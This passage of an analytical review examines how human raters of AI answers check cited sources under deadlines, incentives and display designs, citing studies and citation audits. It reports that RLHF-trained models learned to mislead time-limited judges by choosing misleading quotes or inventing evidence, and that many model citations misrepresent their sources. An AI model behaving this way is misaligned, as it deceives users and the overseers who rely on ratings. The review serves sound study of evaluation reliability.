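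Bansal's 2025 Guardian article, *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, gives the clearest account of a deadline changing. One rater at the contractor GlobalLogic said her time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating responses of about 500 words each fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. Another described comparing two responses and rating, among other things, whether they cited accurate sources.

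A shorter limit cuts checking time by a larger percentage than total time, because reading takes as long as before. At 360 words a minute, two 500-word responses take 2.8 minutes to read. That leaves about 27 minutes for checking in a 30-minute task and 12 minutes in a 15-minute one, so halving the limit cuts checking time by 55%. Twelve minutes is enough to check twelve easy pages, or four at the pace of Niwa and colleagues' annotators, if the rater does nothing else. A three-minute limit would leave 13 seconds, although the tasks with that limit in 2023 may have involved shorter answers.

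Raters also described pressure to work quickly even without an exact time limit. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who worked on an AI shopping search for Google, said her managers first told her not to worry about time. Within days they were asking why a task had taken an hour, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". When two raters disagreed, GlobalLogic held a meeting to settle it. A rater who had opened the source and could point to the passage might have an advantage there, but one worker told Bansal that the more domineering rater usually won.

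The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggests that these complaints are common. More than half of the workers with time targets said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. One said she fact-checked all day under close monitoring, with five minutes per task. More than 60% had skipped or escalated tasks because they had too little time, and a third did so every week. If annotators skip long answers with many citations instead of rushing them, those answers will go to annotators willing to rate them in the time allowed, who may be the ones who check least.

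In the blog post *digital boss*, Salomons (2026), a former AI trainer, describes performance scores calculated from time spent, and software that gave a task to someone else if he ran over time. His work included reviewing AI output, but he doesn't mention citations.

Google told Bloomberg and the Guardian that these ratings do not directly affect its models. It also told the Guardian that they are one of many measures of how well its systems work. If so, hurried ratings would distort Google's assessment of its products more than the products themselves. Raters say they don't know how the company uses their work, so they can't confirm or contradict Google's account.

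### Experiments on deadlines and rewards

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested deadlines directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants played a doctor choosing medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of treatment rules, and sometimes an AI recommendation. To create time pressure, the researchers showed one timer for the whole session and another for the current puzzle.

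In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers and some without. When participants saw the AI's recommendation before making their own choice, those with timers worked faster and accepted more wrong recommendations. Swaroop and colleagues explain this as anchoring, where people start from the AI's answer and adjust it, and a deadline makes them stop sooner.

In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked with timers that switched on and off every five minutes. The results were mixed, but participants who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the timers disappeared. If annotators are similar, relaxing their deadlines may not bring back careful checking immediately, because they will have learned a faster way to work.

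The experiments show that time pressure reduces scrutiny of an AI's advice, so raters in a hurry probably open fewer links. The effect on opening sources could well be larger than the effect in these experiments, where participants solved puzzles with everything they needed on the screen. Opening a source takes more time, because the rater has to wait for the page and search it for a passage, and it is easier to skip.

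Rewards matter as well as time. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people overrely on AI because they weigh the effort of verifying its answer against the benefit of being right. They tested this in five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit.

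In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was larger. Half of them also saw the AI's suggested route highlighted on the maze, which made a wrong exit easier to spot. Highlighting reduced overreliance by more than twice as much as raising the bonus did (an estimated 2.47 against 0.93). In the fifth study, people chose between a fixed reward for doing the task with less help and a smaller reward for doing it with the AI's explanation. They were willing to give up about two cents more per maze for a highlighted route than for a written explanation.

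This suggests that the formula above is roughly right but should also include the mental effort of checking. Raters may skip checks even when they have plenty of time and lose no money by using it. But incentives can work much better in a maze than in a rating task, because the researchers knew the correct exit and could pay for it, whereas a company usually pays the same for a right label as for a wrong one.

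In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied raters who wanted to be right but had too little time. They asked 35 people hired through Upwork to judge AI answers to questions about long passages. Each judge saw the passage, two possible answers, and the AI's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students judged computer programs in the same way, with ten minutes each.

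The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For answers that were wrong in both versions, this is how often judges accepted them:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges put in as much effort after RLHF as before it. On the questions, they used the full three minutes both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the question passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,750 words. At 360 words a minute, a judge would need over ten minutes to read one, and could read less than a third of it in three. The trained models had also become better at picking quotes that seemed to support a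 wrong answer, or at inventing evidence for it.

Wen and colleagues gave every judge the same time limit, so their results can't show how many of the judges' mistakes a longer limit would have prevented. The rise in mistakes came from the change in the models. The models were also small by today's standards, with about seven billion parameters.

### Handing the task to a chatbot

Annotators short of time can also have a chatbot do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarize scientific abstracts. They point out that workers have a financial reason to do so, because it lets them finish more tasks. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports a similar test with 168 people on Prolific. About 53% had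 copied text, and a classifier flagged 55% of their summaries as AI-written, compared with 9% of the others. These figures suggest that about a third of the summaries were AI-written.

Writing summaries suits chatbots especially well, so these rates may not apply to rating answers. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in ratings, because a choice between A and B has no writing style. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers for their 2026 paper *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using AI, and 28 of those 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign.

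Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects also watch for tasks finished very quickly, and that people have lost their jobs for using AI. This monitoring gives annotators a reason not to work too fast, as well as the usual reasons not to work too slowly. But it gives them no reason to open sources, because someone who reads both answers honestly and checks nothing will look normal.

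Some raters work carelessly for reasons other than time pressure. One contractor told Cox that they used AI because they needed a boost and felt no joy in the work. Another, who had trained models for several companies, said they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

Using a chatbot does not always save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labeling tasks. Those who saw a language model's suggested labels were no faster than those who didn't, but they were more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. Annotators save time mainly by accepting the chatbot's verdict without reviewing it.

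If raters delegate to a chatbot, the number of checks could even increase. A chatbot with web access can open twelve links in the time a person takes to open one, so its rating might rest on more evidence than a hurried human's. But the company would then be paying for a human judgment and getting an AI one, possibly with the same blind spots as the model it is training.

### Why checking might not collapse

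Checking has limited room to fall under time pressure because raters often skip it anyway. In experiments that did not set out to rush people, participants opened sources for between less than a fifth and a little over half of the answers.

Some people also seem to check whatever the incentive. Participants in the Theta experiment earned a fixed fee, and the extra minute that went with opening a source was worth about 25 cents of their time. Anyone who followed the formula strictly would have opened nothing, yet 15% of them opened a source every time. Curiosity or conscience may keep such people checking under moderate time pressure, but a timer that ends the task will stop them too.

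Higher pay does not always make up for a short time limit. Judges in the question task of Wen and colleagues earned $3 for a correct answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour if they spent the full three minutes on each question. They still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers.

*Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) mentions earlier research in which time limits improved crowdworkers' ratings of whether a document was relevant to a search. A time limit may keep people focused when the whole task is on the screen. This benefit is unlikely to carry over to citations, where a rater would have to open another page within the same limit. Swaroop and colleagues also cite research in which time pressure sometimes made people rely less on AI advice, depending on the task and when the pressure began.

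The annotators' testimony also has limits. People with complaints are more likely to talk to a journalist or answer a union's survey, and none of those quoted above said how many sources they opened before and after a deadline changed. But their accounts span several years and several contractors, and Bloomberg's documents confirm the three-minute limits. Raters with so little time probably checked less than they would have with more. In *PaperTrail* (2026), participants had about 20 minutes to complete their tasks, and over half also named lack of time as a barrier.

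### No study both sets deadlines and counts opens

Each of the relevant experiments has one half of what is needed.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Record of opening sources |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | Time pressure, and when the AI's advice appeared | None, as there were no links |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Bonus, difficulty and type of explanation | None, as there were no links |
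| Wen and colleagues | The model, with a fixed time limit | None, as the passage was on the screen |
| *Human Trust in AI Search* | Links, highlighting and other features of the answer | All clicks on the page |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | How the answer showed uncertainty | Clicks on links |
| Theta experiment | Links, explanations and whether the answer was right | Clicks on links |

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) comes close to answering this question because it recorded both clicks and time per task. Participants spent longer on answers with links and less time when the uncertain parts were highlighted. But they chose how long to spend, so the data can't show what they would have skipped under time pressure. The click data from Villavicencio and colleagues have the same limitation because their participants also chose how long to spend.

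To run the missing experiment, researchers could repeat the Theta experiment and give a randomly chosen half of the participants one minute per question. With 308 participants whose habits varied as much as in the original, the experiment would detect a halving of the open rate about 85% of the time. Paying them $3.75 each would cost $1,155. A company could learn more by changing the time limit for some of its own annotators and logging which links they open.

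## What does a rating record when the source was not opened?

If an AI answer about the Harrow Bridge has five links, a rater who doesn't open them can still count them, read the names of the sites and perhaps preview a title. The rating then records whether those details made the answer look careful and credible. It can't record whether the pages agree with the answer, because the rater hasn't read them.

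### What voters rewarded in Search Arena

The best evidence on how citations affect ratings comes from Search Arena, a website where unpaid volunteers, rather than annotators, compare AI systems that search the web. The paper *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 12,652 votes from March to May 2025. Each voter typed their own question, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

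The researchers modeled the votes with the same kind of formula that a reward model uses, plus a term for a feature of the answers:

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m_A - m_B + \beta\,\Delta x)}}$$

$m_A$ and $m_B$ are the general strengths of the two AI models, and $\Delta x$ is how much more of some feature, such as the number of cited sources, answer A has than answer B. A positive $\beta$ means that voters tended to choose the answer with more of that feature. For the number of cited sources, $\beta$ was 0.209. The researchers normalized the differences, probably by dividing by the standard deviation. If so, an answer that is one standard deviation ahead in cited sources would beat an answer from an equally strong model 55% of the time.

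The researchers then tested whether it mattered what the sources said. Their sample had 780 conversations, about 100 for each of eight types of request (such as looking up a fact or recommending a product), and over 20,000 web pages. A Gemini model split each answer into claims, paired every claim with the page it cited, and labeled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. People checked some of the labels.

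| Claim–citation pairs | Coefficient | Chance of winning when one standard deviation ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Page supports the claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Page is irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Page contradicts the claim | Not significant | Unclear |

Voters favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with more supporting ones. Among the irrelevant citations, the researchers found invented connections, loosely related pages and inferences that departed from what the page said. A voter would usually have had to read the cited page to notice these problems.

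The result for contradictions is harder to interpret. If most voters had read the sources, we would expect a clear penalty, but 780 conversations may contain too few contradictions to measure a moderate one.

### Did the voters open the links?

Nobody outside Search Arena can tell how many voters opened a source, because Miroyan and colleagues report no click data in the main text or in the appendices that describe the website and the released data. The links were clickable. King, Miroyan and Wu, in a blog post about the project, write that references make answers feel credible "even if users don't click the links". That is a plausible interpretation of the votes, but they did not measure it.

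Answer length could also explain why irrelevant citations look popular. Voters preferred longer answers, with a coefficient of 0.334, and longer answers have more claims and therefore more citations of every kind. The researchers don't report holding length constant when comparing supporting and irrelevant citations, and they call their analysis "purely correlational".

Voters could see which sites an answer cited without opening them, and this also seems to have influenced their votes. They slightly favored answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavored answers that cited Wikipedia. These effects were about a third as large as the effect for the number of citations. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for questions about recent events.

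### Experiments with bad citations

Randomized experiments avoid the problem with length because researchers decide which answers get citations. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral ran a preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population. Adding reference links raised participants' trust in AI search answers, even when the links were incorrect or hallucinated.

Li and Aral's experiment is stronger evidence than the Search Arena votes that a bad citation can help an answer. But its participants rated how much they trusted an answer, while a preference label records a choice between two answers. If both answers have bad citations, much of the advantage cancels out.

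Ding and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence because random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. Ouyang and Narechania found that their 12 students were satisfied with most of the nine AI systems, including some with less accurate references, such as Qwen. With so few students, this is only a hint that people don't notice inaccurate references.

### How often would the source have failed?

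Three audits from May and June 2026 found that many citations were inaccurate, so ratings based on appearances could do harm.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, collected answers from ten AI models to 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They scored 761,495 citations from 1 to 5 for how faithfully the answer reflected the cited source, and counted a 1 or 2 as a failure. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested the citations in research reports by 14 models. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers three models' answers to biomedical research questions.

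| Audit | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | The answer distorts or invents what the source says | 30.6% overall, 12.3–44.9% by model |
| Onweller and colleagues | The source contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves it uncertain | 23–61% for the leading companies' models |
| *OpenBioRQ* | The paper exists but does not support the claim | 15.9% overall |

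The rates depend heavily on the definition of failure. The rate in *OpenBioRQ* was 15.9%, but it would be 62.6% if it included the 46.7% of citations that only partly supported their claims. The rates also depend on the judge. All three audits used AI models to judge the citations, and the rate of wrong papers in *OpenBioRQ* was 10.6% according to a second judge.

Onweller and colleagues' figures may be too high. When one citation followed several sentences, their software treated it as a citation for all of them, so an author who meant to cite the source only for the last sentence would get several failures.

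Seo and colleagues think their figures are too low, because they could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited pages and the missing pages were often forum posts. Their questions also came from fields such as medicine, law and finance, where questions are harder to answer correctly than those about everyday facts. None of the audits covers models released after June 2026, so the current rate could be lower.

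Raters would catch some of these failures just by clicking the link. In the Seo audit, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that no longer existed. Most failures take more work to find. In the Onweller audit, all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7% of the citations supported their claims. So at least 46% of its citations led to a relevant page that didn't support the claim. A rater who opened one of these pages and checked only the topic would probably have been satisfied.

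Cited sources supported fewer of the models' claims when the models did more research. Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 use between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as web searches, for each report. As the number of calls rose, the share of claims supported by their sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude. Over 92% of the cited pages were on topic throughout, so a rater who looked only at the links would have noticed no decline.

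Raters who don't open the sources can also miss large differences between answers that agree. Seo and colleagues describe a question about vitamin A in fish oil on which all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of those citations misrepresented their source. Without opening the sources, a rater might have recognized the blogs from their names but would not have noticed the misrepresentation.

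Seo and colleagues also counted a citation as flawed if the type of source did not suit the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question (27.1% of citations), or if the source's purpose conflicted with the user's, such as an advertisement cited for a factual question (5.1%). Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of responses had at least one flawed citation.

### When does an unsupported citation pay?

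Raters can reward unsupported citations even if some of them check carefully. Suppose that a citation raises a rating by $b$ when the rater doesn't notice a fault, and lowers it by $d$ when the rater finds that the source doesn't support the claim. Both are relative to the same answer with no citation. Let $q$ be the share of ratings in which the rater opens the source, and $s$ the share of those in which the rater catches the fault. On average, an unsupported citation changes the rating by

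$$(1 - qs)\,b - qs\,d$$

This is positive, so the unsupported citation pays, when

$$\frac{d}{b} < \frac{1 - qs}{qs}$$

Suppose 26 out of 100 raters open the source, all 26 catch the fault, and each takes away $2b$, while each of the other 74 adds $b$. The bad citation loses $52b$ and gains $74b$, for a net gain of $22b$.

The table shows how large the penalty would have to be, as a multiple of the gain, to remove the incentive for unsupported citations. The first column uses open rates from the experiments described earlier, none of which involved annotators. The last column assumes that people who open a source catch 37% of faults, because 37% of participants who opened one in the Theta experiment ended up with the right answer when Theta was wrong.

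| Share of ratings with an open | Every opener catches the fault | 37% of openers catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 55.7% (graduates, medical questions) | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 25.8% (Theta experiment) | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| 9.77% (Ding and colleagues, hovers only) | 9.2 | 27 |

The 9.77% figure includes hovers, so the true thresholds in that row are probably higher. The 37% is a rough substitute because rejecting a wrong answer is different from noticing that a page doesn't support a claim. It could be too high, because some participants would have been right without the source. Theta's pages were also mostly accurate and relevant, which made its errors easier to find than a subtle mismatch between a page and a claim.

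Nobody has measured $d/b$ for annotators. The nearest evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, whose participants gave an average trust rating of 7.55 to answers whose random citations they had hovered over, and 7.73 to answers with no citations. That suggests a penalty of about 0.18 points, or 1.4 times the 0.13-point gain from random citations. Either effect could be zero, and people who hovered may have been suspicious already. But with a ratio near 1.4, unsupported citations would raise the average rating in five of the six cases in the table.

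A citation that supports its claim still does better, because it earns $b$ whether or not a rater opens it. An unsupported one earns $b - qs(b + d)$ on average, where $q$ is the open rate, $s$ is the share of openers who catch the fault, and $d$ is the penalty. At an open rate of 25.8% and a penalty twice the gain, the unsupported citation earns about $0.23b$ if every opener catches the fault, and $0.71b$ if 37% do. Whether a model learns to find good sources therefore depends on how much harder they are to find than bad ones.

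Reward models can weaken even this incentive. A reward model that receives only the question and the answers has to give supported and unsupported citations the same score if they look alike. If 30.6% of citations are unsupported, as in the Seo audit, and every rater who opens a source notices when it doesn't support the claim, the average citation scores about $0.76b$ at the same open rate and penalty. The reward model would learn to give that score to good and bad citations alike, spreading the penalties from careful raters across all of them.

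### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats the chance of opening a source as fixed, but raters may open sources more often when an answer looks suspicious, which would reduce the benefit of bad citations. In the Theta experiment, however, participants opened sources about equally often for right and wrong answers.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, five citations raised trust barely more than one did. Each extra citation still gives raters another chance to find a fault, so adding many bad citations to an answer may raise its rating less than adding one.

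Taking the majority vote of several raters can increase the expected gain from a bad citation. If three raters judge each answer and each independently has a 25.8% chance of catching the fault, the chance that at least two of them catch it is only 16.5%. A developer that keeps only the majority verdict would often discard the objection of the one rater who checked. The penalty for a caught fault would have to be about five times the gain from an uncaught one to remove the advantage of citing badly, compared with 2.9 times with a single rater.

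The largest omission is probably what raters already know.

### Errors that raters catch without opening anything

A rater who knows that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1934 doesn't need a source to reject an answer that says 1931. In the Theta experiment, participants who had links but opened none were still right in 24.2% of the cases where Theta was wrong, though some of them probably guessed.

If a share $k$ of the raters who open nothing spot the fault anyway, the share of faults that raters catch rises from $qs$ to

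$$qs + (1 - q)\,k$$

With the Theta figures, the chance of catching a bad citation is 27%, and the penalty needed to make one unprofitable falls from 9.5 times the gain to about 2.6 times. Annotators with subject expertise would probably catch more, which would lower the necessary penalty further.

But a rater's own knowledge helps only when the claim is false. If the answer gives the correct year and cites a page that doesn't mention it, a knowledgeable rater will probably approve both the answer and its citation. Raters' knowledge therefore discourages false claims much more than unsupported ones.

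Researchers who judge answers in their own field seem less impressed by citations than Search Arena voters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two sets of comparisons between AI answers to scientific questions. One contains 12,249 comparisons judged by 102 researchers, and the other has 169 judged by a pool of 31 annotators with PhD-level training. The table shows how much more or less likely an answer was to win when it was one standard deviation ahead on a given feature, with answer length and content held constant.

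| Feature | 102 researchers | 31 PhD annotators |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatches between citations and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |

This is the main evidence against the idea that raters simply reward citations. It may conflict less with Search Arena than it seems to, though, because the two studies measured different things. Hou and colleagues estimated the effects of diversity and number together. Their diversity score is

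$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer with ten citations to ten papers scores 3.3, while one with five citations to each of two papers scores 1. If two answers have the same diversity score, the one with more citations is mostly citing the same papers again. The researchers may therefore have disliked repetition and still liked a long list of different sources.

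The penalty for mismatches shows that careful raters notice citation numbers with no entry in the reference list and entries that the text never cites. Raters could spot both by reading the answer to the end, without opening a source. Both groups had access to the cited papers, but Hou and colleagues don't report how often raters opened them, and their results are also correlations.

Search Arena's votes also contain information about quality. Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjusted for guessing in the same way as the agreement figures for annotators, that is a score of 0.36, between those of Anthropic's early annotators (0.26) and WebGPT's (0.48).

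However, we can't infer much from this agreement about whether the cited sources supported the answers. The voters and experts could have agreed because both liked clear, thorough answers, and the researchers don't say whether the experts opened the sources. Miroyan and colleagues treat a vote as a sign of preference, not correctness. Liu and colleagues had already found that answers people call useful can be poorly cited.

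### AI judges that can't open the source

Hou and colleagues also had four openly available AI models judge the same pairs of scientific answers, without the cited papers. All four tended to prefer answers with more diverse sources. On the larger set, this effect was 5.2 to 7.5 points, at least twice as strong as among the researchers. None clearly penalized mismatched references.

Hou and colleagues then altered the reference list of one answer in each of the 169 pairs from the smaller set. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years created faults visible in the text, and made all four judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose that answer.

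Another test kept the titles but swapped the web addresses, so the links led to the wrong papers. A rater who clicked a link and read the title would have noticed the mismatch at once. The judges' preference for the tampered answer fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the change was statistically significant for just two of the four judges.

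## What makes raters check more often or more accurately?

Raters look at evidence more reliably when the task requires it than when the interface only makes it easy. They also judge more accurately when they are given the relevant passage, at least if it comes without a verdict. Most of these findings come from people on Prolific. The participants most like annotators were trained assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who judged whether sources supported AI answers.

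### Making sources easier to reach

One way to improve checking is to make it faster. Highlighted passages saved Slobodkin and colleagues' annotators about 25 seconds per sentence. Commercial products usually offer less help, such as a small preview when the user hovers over a citation.

In a 2026 experiment, He and Liu compared four ways of displaying sources. They paid 372 people from Prolific $4 each to write a short essay on a policy question with an AI assistant, which took a median of 23 minutes. The assistant cited about 26 sources per session. Every layout offered the same title, site name and snippet for each source, and participants could click to read the source itself.

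| Layout | Sources opened per person | Share of citations shown | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List hidden behind a button | 4.48 | 17% | 69 seconds |
| Preview on hovering | 1.22 | 5% | 23 seconds |
| List at the end of each answer | 2.23 | 9% | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar next to the text | 2.61 | 10% | 52 seconds |

Participants opened the fewest sources when they could preview them and the most when they had to expand a list. He and Liu suggest that expanding the list commits people to reading. Alternatively, the preview may have told people what they wanted to know without opening the page. In every layout, participants opened less than one source per answer on average. They spent 15 to 20 seconds on each, while an easy check probably takes a minute.

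The layout had no measurable effect on trust, but it did affect the critical thinking scores that a language model gave the essays. In the sidebar group, scores rose with the number of citations the assistant gave, but in most other groups they stayed flat or fell. With few citations, the sidebar group scored lower than the group with the hidden list, and He and Liu's estimates imply that the two would score equally at roughly 20 citations. An annotator comparing two answers with ten links each would be near that point. However, the scores measured how well people used sources in an argument, not whether they noticed unsupported claims.

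*PaperTrail* tested a more elaborate display on 26 unpaid volunteers from NASA's research staff. The display splits an AI answer about a set of research papers into claims, matches each claim to evidence in the papers, and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. In the comparison interface, participants could click a highlighted sentence to see the source text behind it. Each person did two tasks, one with each interface, to improve a 300-word AI-written text about research on Mars missions.

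| | Source text only | Claims matched to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The detailed display made people trust the AI less, but they changed its text about as little as before. Over half of them said lack of time was a barrier, and some complained that the system was slow. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

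The study measured reliance by how little of the text people changed. This is a poor measure of checking, because someone who checks every claim and finds no mistakes will change nothing. One participant made no edits but questioned the AI to verify its answers. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they rushed through without using the interface. Those who rushed may be the most similar to hurried annotators, so the results probably show how the display works for fairly conscientious users.

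### Requiring people to look

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, compared people who had to search for evidence with people who were simply given it. They paid 560 US adults from Prolific $3 each to rate the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and AI models wrote a true, a subtly false and an absurd answer to each. For example, the true answer to what happens if you swallow gum was that it passes through the body. The subtly false answer added that it can often block the intestines, and in the absurd one it wrapped itself around the organs and caused uncontrollable laughter.

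The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to run a Google search, starting from a prefilled query, and upload a screenshot of the results.

| Average accuracy rating | No results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
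| Subtly false answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Absurd answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Gap between true and subtly false | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Showing people search results roughly doubled the gap between their ratings of true and subtly false answers. The gap was slightly wider when people did the searching themselves, entirely because they rated true answers higher. The evidence was about equally good in both groups, with about 91% of the results containing a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI supplies evidence for its own answer.

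These results suggest that companies should show raters the evidence on screen, since this gave most of the benefit and saved raters the work of searching. But neither kind of search made people good at spotting subtle errors, and both groups still rated the subtly false answers above the midpoint of the scale on average. A screenshot also can't prove that someone read the search results, though it does prove that they ran the search.

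Raters might also check more often if the AI admits doubt. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, describes a pilot study with six people in which a chatbot began some of its answers with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source for 70% of these answers and 30% of the others. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, and some of the figures are odd. They imply that participants who hadn't opened the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about six in ten with a matching one, although they had no way to tell the two apart.

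Larger experiments give little support for this remedy. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, participants opened fewer sources when the answer came with uncertainty scores. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, rewording the answers changed the share that got a click by only about four percentage points.

### Changing the rating task

Some changes to the task are already in use, but nobody can tell how much they help without a comparison group. Liu and colleagues showed that annotators can judge whether sources support an answer separately from whether the answer is useful, and can paste in the passage that supports each claim. Experiments have also planted false citations and logged when people open sources, but for annotation these are better described as proposals.

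An annotator who only has to pick the better answer can skip the sources undetected. If the form also asks whether each citation supports its claim, the annotator has to check the source or make up an answer. This works only if the question is compulsory and the company collecting the ratings uses the answers, which was not the case for most of the WebGPT project.

A company could help raters avoid missing support by asking them for the closest passage even when they find none that supports the claim. Liu and colleagues' annotators did not have to paste anything in that case. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that some NIST assessors recorded "no support" because they had missed a sentence in the middle or at the end of the passage.

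**Plant false citations as gold items.** The company could write two nearly identical answers about the Harrow Bridge and change one link so that it leads to a page about the bridge that never mentions the opening date. An annotator who opens nothing has an even chance of choosing the sound answer. Suppose that someone who opens the sources gets it right nine times in ten. If the company plants ten such pairs and sets a pass mark of eight, an annotator with probability $p$ of getting each one right passes with probability

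$$\sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

An annotator who opens no sources has a 5.5% chance of passing the test, and one who checks them has a 93% chance. If one task in twenty is planted, an annotator has to complete 200 tasks to finish the test, which takes 20 hours at six minutes each.

Planted citations would also remove the need in Gao and colleagues' payment rule for a trusted evaluator to open the sources. The company already knows the correct label because it changed the link itself.

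Choosing the right kind of fault for gold items is difficult. In the pilot by Sohn and colleagues, half of the answers had an unrelated source. Participants who opened the source accepted about 16% of answers when it was unrelated and 58% when it matched. But an unrelated page is easy to recognize from its title, so annotators would learn from such gold items to glance at titles. The NASA page about an exoplanet would be a better model, because its title fits the claim and the problem is apparent only from its text. However, honest annotators will disagree more often about the right label when the faults are subtler.

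Paying raters by the hour removes the financial penalty for checking sources, but unlike the larger bonus in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, it doesn't reward accuracy. WebGPT's contractors earned an hourly wage, but OpenAI did not report a comparison with piece rates.

A company could easily log how often its annotators open sources. Paying or punishing annotators based on these logs would be risky, because anyone can open a page and close it without reading it. It would be better to compare the labels of annotators who opened the sources with those of annotators who judged the same answers without opening them. If the labels differed, the company could give more weight to the first group's labels in training.

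### Letting a model judge support

A model can read a cited passage in seconds, so it could check every citation in an answer. The most detailed comparison of human and model checking comes from TREC, a series of evaluations for which NIST provides the assessors. Thakur and colleagues compared these assessors with GPT-4o on answers that 45 AI systems gave to 36 questions. Both judged whether the first passage cited for each sentence gave it full, partial or no support. The assessors were given the passage, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, so they did not have to open a link.

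For 22 of the questions, the assessors worked from scratch. For the other 14, they could see GPT-4o's label while they decided.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement with GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Agreement adjusted for guessing | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o found more support than the assessor | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-4o found less support than the assessor | 13% | 8% |

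GPT-4o ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the assessors did, although its agreement with them was only 56%. Thakur and colleagues counted full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. An answer's weighted precision is the average score over its judged citations, and its weighted recall is the average over all its sentences. For example, an answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one with no citation has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5.

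The researchers measured how well two rankings agree with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when the order is identical and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both judges put in the same order is

$$\frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

When the assessors judged from scratch, $\tau$ between their precision rankings of whole systems and GPT-4o's was 0.884, so the two agreed on the order of about 94% of pairs. For individual answers, $\tau$ was 0.47, which means they agreed on about 74% of pairs. Errors on single answers largely cancel out when averaged over a whole system. A preference label compares two individual answers, so the lower figure is more relevant to training.

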